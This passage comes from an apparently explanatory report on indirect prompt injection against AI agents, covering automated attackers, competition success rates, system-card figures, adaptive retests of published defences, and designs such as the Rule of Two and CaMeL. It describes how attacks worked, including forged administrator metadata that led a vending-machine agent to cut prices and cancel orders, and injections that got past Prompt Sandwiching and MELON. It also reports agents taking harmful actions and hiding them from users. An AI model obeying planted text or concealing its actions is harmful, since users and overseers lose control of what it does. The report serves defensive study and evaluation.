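OpenAI ran into the same narrowing with GPT-Red, which it trains to attack its own models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-play in which the attacker and defenders learn together. The attacker can alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if that attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses.

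The training tasks covered email, coding and web browsing. Some used screenshots like those used by OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, and let GPT-Red change an advertisement or a block of comments on the page. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, far more than most outside testers could afford.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked that model in scenarios based on the 2025 competition, its average success rate across attempts was below 4%. Although the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, the model had been trained against the same attacker, so the low rate is weaker evidence that it can resist techniques GPT-Red never tries.

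GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It made the agent cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used forged metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator.

### Finding injections that are already there

A developer may also need to know whether an agent's mailbox or document store already contains an injection, and which tool would bring it into the model's input. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for this by sending the agent ordinary requests, such as asking it to list and quote recent emails. The program first maps the agent's tools and sources, then aims requests at each one. It reads the record of every run to trace suspicious instructions to their source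 and the tool that retrieved them. When it finds one, it temporarily blocks that source or instruction so that it can search elsewhere.

In a test on AgentDojo with Gemini 3.1 Pro and injections from AgentVigil, a strong automated attacker, PI-Hunter found 83.4% of the compromised sources, while a red-teaming agent without this procedure found 25.5%. About a fifth of the sources PI-Hunter flagged were false alarms. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a filter that screens out injections, PI-Hunter found only 29.6%, against 15.4% for the other agent.

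The same tracing could help after a failure, when a developer has the agent's records but doesn't know which document caused it. So far the evidence comes from benchmarks, where the researchers knew how many injections there were. In a real mailbox, a developer could not tell how many the program had missed.

### People and software on the same targets

Wallace and colleagues compared software with human attackers on scenarios from the 2025 competition. They replaced the human-written injections with ones written by software, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when limited to a single attack, and better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did even with testing. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own attacker, GPT-Red, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

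Wang and colleagues make a less useful comparison between PIMiner and people. PIMiner broke 28.6% of 21 IPI Arena scenarios on its first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while people in the competition averaged 1.0%. However, the human figure comes from a different study, and PIMiner had already practised on other scenarios against the same model.

Even the direct comparison covers only part of a tester's job, because the benchmark already specified where the injection went and what the attack should achieve. In EchoLeak, the researchers had to discover that a Teams service would pass stolen data to an outside server, which they could not have learned by rewording the email. AutoPI is also given the location and goal. Its sweep requires every injection to state the goal directly, so it would miss the forged records that Choi and colleagues describe, which work without an instruction.

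Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. This is plausible, but software can also find new techniques. GPT-Red independently found an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, at about the same time as Ye and colleagues. Nobody has measured whether people or software find more new classes of attack when both are free to choose where and how to attack.

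Judging impact also requires knowing the product. A benchmark's checker records whether an action took place, but a $0.50 price matters much less in an office vending machine than in a large online shop. People chose the three goals for the vending-machine attack and gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. The email assistant's tester could likewise choose the routes and harms that matter, then let the software try hundreds of wordings on each.

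## How often do attacks succeed against current systems?

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from 0% to 100%. They vary with the model, the attacker's skill, the number of attempts, the part of the product under attack and the definition of success. The largest public set of results comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that supplied scenarios for several of the tests in the previous section. The security firm Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, and the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

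### 271,588 attempts on 13 models

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as online shopping, healthcare and finance, and in 15 it worked on a software project. In the remaining eight, it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which developers call computer use. The user in each scenario had asked for something harmless. The participant wrote one passage of outside text, such as a product review or a comment in a file, to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. Models appeared under random names so that participants could not choose a target by its reputation.

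Participants could try an attack, see how the agent responded and submit it for judging only if the result looked promising. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, who submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues report an overall success rate of 3.2%, based on all attempts, but the rate would be 12.8% if based only on submissions.

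Participants successfully attacked every model. Their success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000. But they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

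More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Within the Claude family, larger models were harder to attack, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

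### Two judges and a hidden attack

In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges. One was a program that checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. The other was a language model that read the agent's final turn and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, each needing a score above 7. Concealment was always one of the criteria, so the answer could not reveal the planted text or the harmful action to the user. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the language model read it, so an injection could not also manipulate the judge.

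Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to be concealed because users tend to read only an agent's final answer. Many products also show a log of tool calls, but these logs are long, and few people would check one after asking for a summary of their email. If an agent marks an important message as read and then gives a normal-looking summary, the user has no reason to check.

The requirement makes the success rates considerably lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the second judge, so its 0.5% success rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Which rate is the right one to use depends on whether the user could undo the harm if the agent admitted it, which may be possible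 for a deleted file but not for a customer list sent to a stranger.

### How far the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". Their attackers had advantages an outsider would lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew the exact tool call they had to produce, and could see which tools the agent had already used. Someone attacking the email assistant wouldn't know what the employee had just asked or how the software labelled the message to be deleted. The planted text also always reached the model, whereas a real email reaches it only if a search retrieves it.

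Besides the concealment requirement, other features of the competition pushed the rates down. The rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners', and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An attacker with a proven attack does much better than the average. When the organisers reran attacks that had once worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model.

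The single-turn limit excludes attackers who adapt to the agent's replies. VentureBeat reports that in a test of GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack ran over several turns. A jailbreaker talks to the model directly, which the sender of one email cannot do. But an assistant that answers email automatically would also let an outsider exchange several messages with the model.

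The term "upper bound" therefore reasonably describes what the attackers knew, but it is not a limit on how often a skilled attacker with time to prepare would cause harm.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks on one model also work on others by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They used at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

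How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who practises only on a weak model that anyone can download would thus gain little against the most robust ones, while an attack that breaks the most robust model can probably be used against almost any other.

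The 44 attacks are a small sample, and they may exaggerate how well attacks transfer because participants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on the next. Still, some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One participant's template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with minimal changes.

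A developer can train against such a template once it has examples, and the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. The competition's rates therefore describe the models as they were when tested, and most of those models now have successors.

### Later rounds and newer models

Dziemian and colleagues promised quarterly updates, and later rounds followed. Two developers have reported results from these rounds in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses 1,130 attacks from a round in the first quarter of the year, which had 28 new scenarios. These attacks had transferred well between the models that participants targeted.

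| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

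OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses 1,810 attacks from the first-quarter round and another round in April. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is clearly more robust than Sol, but its 8.5% can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Sol's rate differs by seven percentage points between the two companies' reports. The attacks or the test conditions must therefore differ enough to affect the results.

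Some of the differences in test conditions are known. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had them. This difference could only have made the Claude models look worse by comparison. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The choice of attacks also matters, because participants in the competition had aimed them at particular models. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the rest because that model was one of the targets. Neither company's figures cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which came out later.

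OpenAI also measures robustness with GPT-Red, the automated attacker described in the previous section. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Anthropic's table ranks the three models in the opposite order, with Luna by far the easiest to attack, so a buyer choosing one to handle email could pick a different model depending on which test they used.

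The improvement from Sol to Astra also differs between the two kinds of test. Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks was 0.21%, compared with Sol's 3.77%, an eighteenfold drop. Against attacks from the public competition, the rate fell about threefold. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on single attempts and the second on 15 attempts. But, as with GPT-5.6, the larger improvement was against the kind of attacker OpenAI had used in training.

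Direct attacks now rarely succeed in OpenAI's tests. GPT-Red managed it in about 0.05% of attempts on Sol and 0.01% on Astra.

### Why 15 attempts add less than expected

The tester's formula for independent runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a single-attempt rate *p* of 3.1% and *n* = 15 attempts, it gives

1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 38%.

Anthropic reports 20.0%. For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2%, the formula gives about 3%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding may explain much of the gap for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%, but it can't explain the gap for Sol.

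A shortfall like Sol's is what one would expect if the model is weak in some scenarios and strong in the rest. Suppose that attacks have a 14% chance of working in 22% of the scenarios, and never work in the other 78%. The average rate for one attempt is 0.22 × 0.14, or 3.1%. Fifteen attempts will break nearly all the weak scenarios and none of the others, so the average chance of at least one success is

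0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵) ≈ 20%.

These numbers fit Sol's results closely, though other combinations would also fit. In general, if the chance of success varies between scenarios, the average success rate over 15 attempts is lower than the formula predicts from the average *p*. Extra attempts add little in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or hardly ever will.

The interpretation also depends on how the testers chose the 15 attempts. OpenAI averages the results over scenarios, but neither company specifies whether the attempts were 15 different attacks or included repeats. Repeating one attack could explain the shortfall, because an attack that fails once is likely to fail again. Drawing different attacks from a fixed collection could not explain it, because that would make at least one success more likely than the formula predicts. Sol's figures therefore show that failures cluster,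 but not whether they cluster in certain scenarios or around certain attacks.

Anthropic's other tests for Opus 5 measure this more directly, because they fix the number of attempts on each scenario and count how many scenarios fail. In a test of computer use, Gray Swan's attack program Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and no additional safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in one scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about nine of the 14 would have failed at least once.

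A test in a web browser had a similar result. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, with ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios. The roughly 48 successful attacks were all in 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time on average. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

In an older Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, but more than 99% with 100.

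Because successful attacks are concentrated in particular scenarios, an average success rate is a poor guide for a company with one product. Its email assistant may resemble the 13 scenarios in which Opus 5 never failed, or the one in which attacks worked 7.5% of the time. The company's testers have to find out which, and they can't do so from a system card. The average is more useful for estimating the harm from an attack that reaches many different products. If instructions planted in a web page succeed 0.2% of the time on average and 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 will follow them, however unevenly the weakness is distributed across the 10,000.

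### The same model on different surfaces

How often attacks succeed can depend on the "surface", developers' term for the kind of environment in which an agent works, such as a code editor or a browser. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without additional safeguards. In a graphical interface, also without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and with 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. That test may have had 14 scenarios, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and Anthropic's later test of computer use has 14.

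Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares four models on three surfaces. The rates below are with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The figures in brackets show the scenarios broken at least once.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
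| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed almost as often as Opus 4.8 in the browser, although its coding results alone would make it look like one of the safest models available. Anthropic always runs its browser product with some safeguards, and adding them sharply lowers the failure rates there, but the raw rates show that a good result on one surface guarantees little on another.

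The columns are less comparable than the rows, because the attackers also differed. For the coding test, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then used that trained attacker on the newer ones. For computer use, Shade trained directly on the test scenarios. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see them. The higher browser rates may therefore partly reflect better attacks, and a zero can likewise reflect weaker ones. Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.6 yet failed in 7.03% of coding attempts, and the two models' figures alone do not show whether the model had become weaker or the attacks stronger.

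The competition does not give a simple ranking of surfaces either, because the weakest surface varied by model. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, and Opus 4.5 was also weaker in computer use. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suggest that coding attacks succeeded less often because those records may resemble the models' safety training.

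Success rates on the LivePI benchmark differ even more between surfaces. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists overall rates from May 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, ranging from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the group-chat cases, its *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for all five models. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result is plausible. An assistant in a group chat may be expected to take requests from several people, so a planted request looks less out of place there than in a web page.

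Extended thinking has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. Without it, the success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. In the competition's transfer tests, 30% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without. Most of the other models in the competition ran with thinking turned off, which is another reason not to apply their rates directly to products that use it.

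### 6,000 failed emails

In a public challenge, people made about 6,000 attempts to attack an assistant built on Opus 4.6 by emailing it, and every attempt failed. This is reassuring because the target was a working assistant and the attackers could reach it only by email, as a real outsider would. If the attempts had been independent and representative of real attacks, zero successes in 6,000 would put the true success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence.

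Neither condition is likely to hold. Many participants probably tried similar ideas, so the challenge tested far fewer than 6,000 distinct attacks. They also attacked a single assistant in one scenario, and the clustering in Anthropic's tests shows that a model can resist hundreds of attacks in one scenario and fail repeatedly in another. Opus 4.6, the same model, failed in most scenarios of the computer-use test. The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers would struggle against an assistant set up in that way, but it provides little evidence about assistants with different tools or attackers who can practise in private first.

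A June 2026 study tested shopping agents, which the email challenge did not cover, but it used older GPT-5 and Gemini models. It can help designers see where a shopping agent is vulnerable to attack, though its attack success rates would be out of date for a product built on a current model.

### Benchmarks, and who runs them

Much of the research on these attacks uses AgentDojo, which anyone can run, so researchers can compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench also test agents against text planted in tool results, while WASP and OS-Harm test agents that operate a computer. According to Dziemian and colleagues, none of these benchmarks covers coding agents or requires the attack to stay hidden from the user.

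A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative as developers improve their models. The automated attackers in the previous section succeeded in very few AgentDojo scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on Agent Red Teaming, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has retired two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score on an old collection of attacks may mean only that the model has learned to resist those attacks, so both companies now also use attackers that improve over time.

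Developers differ in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in June 2026. Anthropic had published results for Opus 4.8 on four surfaces and for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on connectors. Meta's published work included AgentDojo, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6 in August and the Gray Swan results for Astra in September, and Google has since published figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

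Even so, most of the current figures come from the companies whose products they describe. A developer can choose which tests to report, which settings to use and when to retire a benchmark. The involvement of Gray Swan and of the British and American government institutes that helped with the benchmark gives some protection against this. But Gray Swan is not fully independent of the developers. Anthropic proposed the original competition, several companies helped design its scenarios, and Anthropic uses Gray Swan's software in its own tests.

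Anthropic has previously reported results from a bug bounty in which outsiders directly attacked its latest model at the time. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card in July, so the published coding and computer-use results for that model come only from automated attacks and from attacks that people wrote against other models.

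## Which fixes hold when they are attacked again?

When a tester reports that a planted email works, the developer can change the assistant so that the same email fails, but this helps little if a reworded email gets through. Researchers distinguish static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks, from adaptive tests, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Many defences against prompt injection that did well in static tests have done badly in adaptive ones.

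### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of attack seemed most likely to work:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would help. They need full access to the model.
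- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, as in RL-Hammer and PISmith.
- In a search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts.
- Human red-teamers, more than 500 of them, attacked the defences in an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
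| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO (for jailbreaks) | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% each |
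| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The original evaluations had mostly reused known attacks or run generic attack programs with little computing power. Several defences had also been trained on such attacks, so a static test mainly measured whether they recognised familiar attacks. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive attacks.

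The successful attacks often exploited how a defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so attackers presented the harmful action as a step the request required. MELON runs the model a second time with only the task of summarising the outside text. An attacker who knew this told the model to ignore the planted instruction when summarising, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

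The study shows that these defences can be broken, but not how easily an outsider could break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their search program received the classifier's confidence score after each try. Someone emailing the company's assistant would not see that score. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

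A later paper, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a weaker attacker that was told only whether an injection had succeeded, not which defence was in use. PIGuard blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues found. The models and attacks differed too, but an attacker who can't see the classifier's score probably has a harder job. Five of the ten defences tested in *AutoDojo* kept the success rate of static attacks on that agent near zero, and of these, only Progent did so against the adaptive attacker. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls and does not try to recognise hostile text.

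### Training the model

The models themselves have changed the most since 2025. Nasr and colleagues noted that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks had failed, while generating new attacks during training had produced some real robustness. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red also generates new attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition.

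The same Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker. Their program starts several teams of language-model agents, each with a strategy. The agents write injections, test them on the target and see how close each one came to succeeding. They share notes on a whiteboard and can look up the best attempts so far. The program can save new strategies from successful injections in a database for later runs.

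The researchers tested this swarm on 100 simulated tasks. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the booking tool returns text meant to make the agent record health measurements in an unrelated application. An attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values. The swarm found working injections even against the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had particularly low resistance.

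Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless goals, so a model could not resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. They also turned off the safeguards outside the Gemini models. The results therefore measure how well a model separates instructions from data, and overstate how often an attacker could steal something from a finished product. But harmless, routine tasks can combine into an attack. Ransomware, for example, lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

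Smaller models show the same gap between static and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with Qwen3-4B, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method and reports tests of its own models with PISmith. Against most of them, PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper sensibly does not count this as a robustness result, since a better-equipped attacker might have found a first success and improved from there.

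### Classifiers and layers of safeguards

An input classifier has to judge a passage without reliable information about what the user wants. One injection that got past the Protect AI filter looked like an office policy about deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate emails. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their own attacks, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

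Designers can make their own tests more demanding by giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence. *MINE* (2026) does this for a method that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model answers a question about it. The attacker planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on another. These figures are more credible than those from a static test, but they cover only one attack design, chosen by the people who built the defence.

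Besides training its models, Anthropic uses two safeguards. Probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode, available in some products, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table compares results with and without these safeguards, taken from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. All figures are with extended thinking, and percentages are shares of attempts.

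| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (auto mode) | 31.5% (81 of 129 scenarios) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Coding (probes only) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use (probes only) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

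In the browser test, 31.5% is about 406 successful attempts out of 1,290, and 0.08% is one. VentureBeat reported that the May system card for Opus 4.8 gave a higher rate with safeguards, 0.5%, or about six successful attempts. The lower July figure is for auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which may explain the difference.

Probes alone helped much less in computer use, where Opus 4.8 failed in one more scenario with them than without. Blocking harmful actions may therefore account for much of the improvement in the browser, though the attacks also differed between the tests. The quality of a layer also matters. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's original safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set cut it to 1.4%. Anthropic described even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

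The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a strong conclusion from zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Anthropic describes attackers who refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but does not mention any who practised against auto mode itself. Most of the 12 defences failed when they were retested in that way. The result also applies only to products that include auto mode. According to VentureBeat, developers who use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's programming interface do not get these safeguards, so a company that builds an email assistant this way would have to add its own.

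Ordinary code can be a more dependable filter when the text to block is known exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets placed in its input, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held checked each answer in application code, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This method suits a password or a key, which has a fixed form. A confidential merger plan is harder to protect this way because the model can paraphrase it.

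### Asking or warning the user

A warning can come too late to stop an attack. Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account, checked emails for malicious instructions and warned the user when it found any. In a case reported in October 2026, the security firm Salt Labs sent it an email containing a small test program in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program on a server while trying to decode the message, and warned the user only afterwards, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Salt Labs disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

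The program was harmless, but the order of events would have been the same for a harmful one. The detector recognised the attack but did not prevent it. To be useful, a check has to block an action until the check is complete, including actions that seem only to read data, such as decoding an attachment.

Asking for approval before each risky action solves the problem of timing, but the user still has to understand what she is approving. The coding agents described earlier based their explanations on a forged comment, and in the attack on Claude Dispatch, a script clicked the buttons. These cases show how approval can fail, but not how often a typical user would approve a harmful action. An approval screen for the email assistant should at least take the recipient and the text from the tool call, not from the model's description of it.

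### The Rule of Two on the email assistant

Some designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit what can happen next. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple version. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

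An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a message.

The email assistant has all three properties, so the company has to remove or restrict one of them.

| Properties kept | Change to the assistant | Attack blocked | What remains open |
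|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only mail from trusted senders | A stranger's planted email | Hostile text that a colleague forwards |
| A and C | It has no access to private mail or files | Theft of confidential data | Fraudulent messages in the company's name |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after the employee approves the draft | Forwarding her files to a stranger | A false summary, or approval without reading |

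Meta considers the second option to have no meaningful impact. That is right for its own example, an agent in a test environment, but it understates the risk from an assistant that can write to customers. The third option suits the employee best, if the restriction covers every way the assistant can send data out. Meta's example travel assistant also limits web requests to addresses from trusted sources, and an assistant would need that limit to stop an attack like EchoLeak.

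Under the third option, the assistant can't answer outsiders while she is away. Meta gives no measurement of this drawback, though it acknowledges that background jobs fit the rule poorly because nobody is there to approve anything. An agent can change its pair of properties during a session, for example by searching the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal files.

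### CaMeL on the email assistant

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three main parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

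Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find her itinerary and send the flight number to a colleague. The privileged model writes a plan to search the mailbox, extract the flight number, and send it to the colleague's address. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the number. If the email contains an instruction to forward password resets, the quarantined model may be misled, but it can't send anything and the plan has no step for forwarding them. If the planted text supplies a different recipient, the interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted email and can refuse to use it.

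An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong flight number. The plan would run as intended, and the colleague would go to meet the wrong plane. As with agent data injection, the harm comes from a false value. To prevent it, the policy would have to treat that value as too unreliable to use.

CaMeL also has difficulty when the user wants outside text to decide the action. If the employee says "do what the facilities manager's email asks", the privileged model can't write a full plan without reading the email. Ma and colleagues found that, across existing defences generally, attacks succeeded much more often on such requests than on those that named the action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL with its policy checks off. In one, the agent was asked to follow a file's instructions precisely and wrote a plan that would carry out whatever tool calls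 the file named, which gave the attacker control again.

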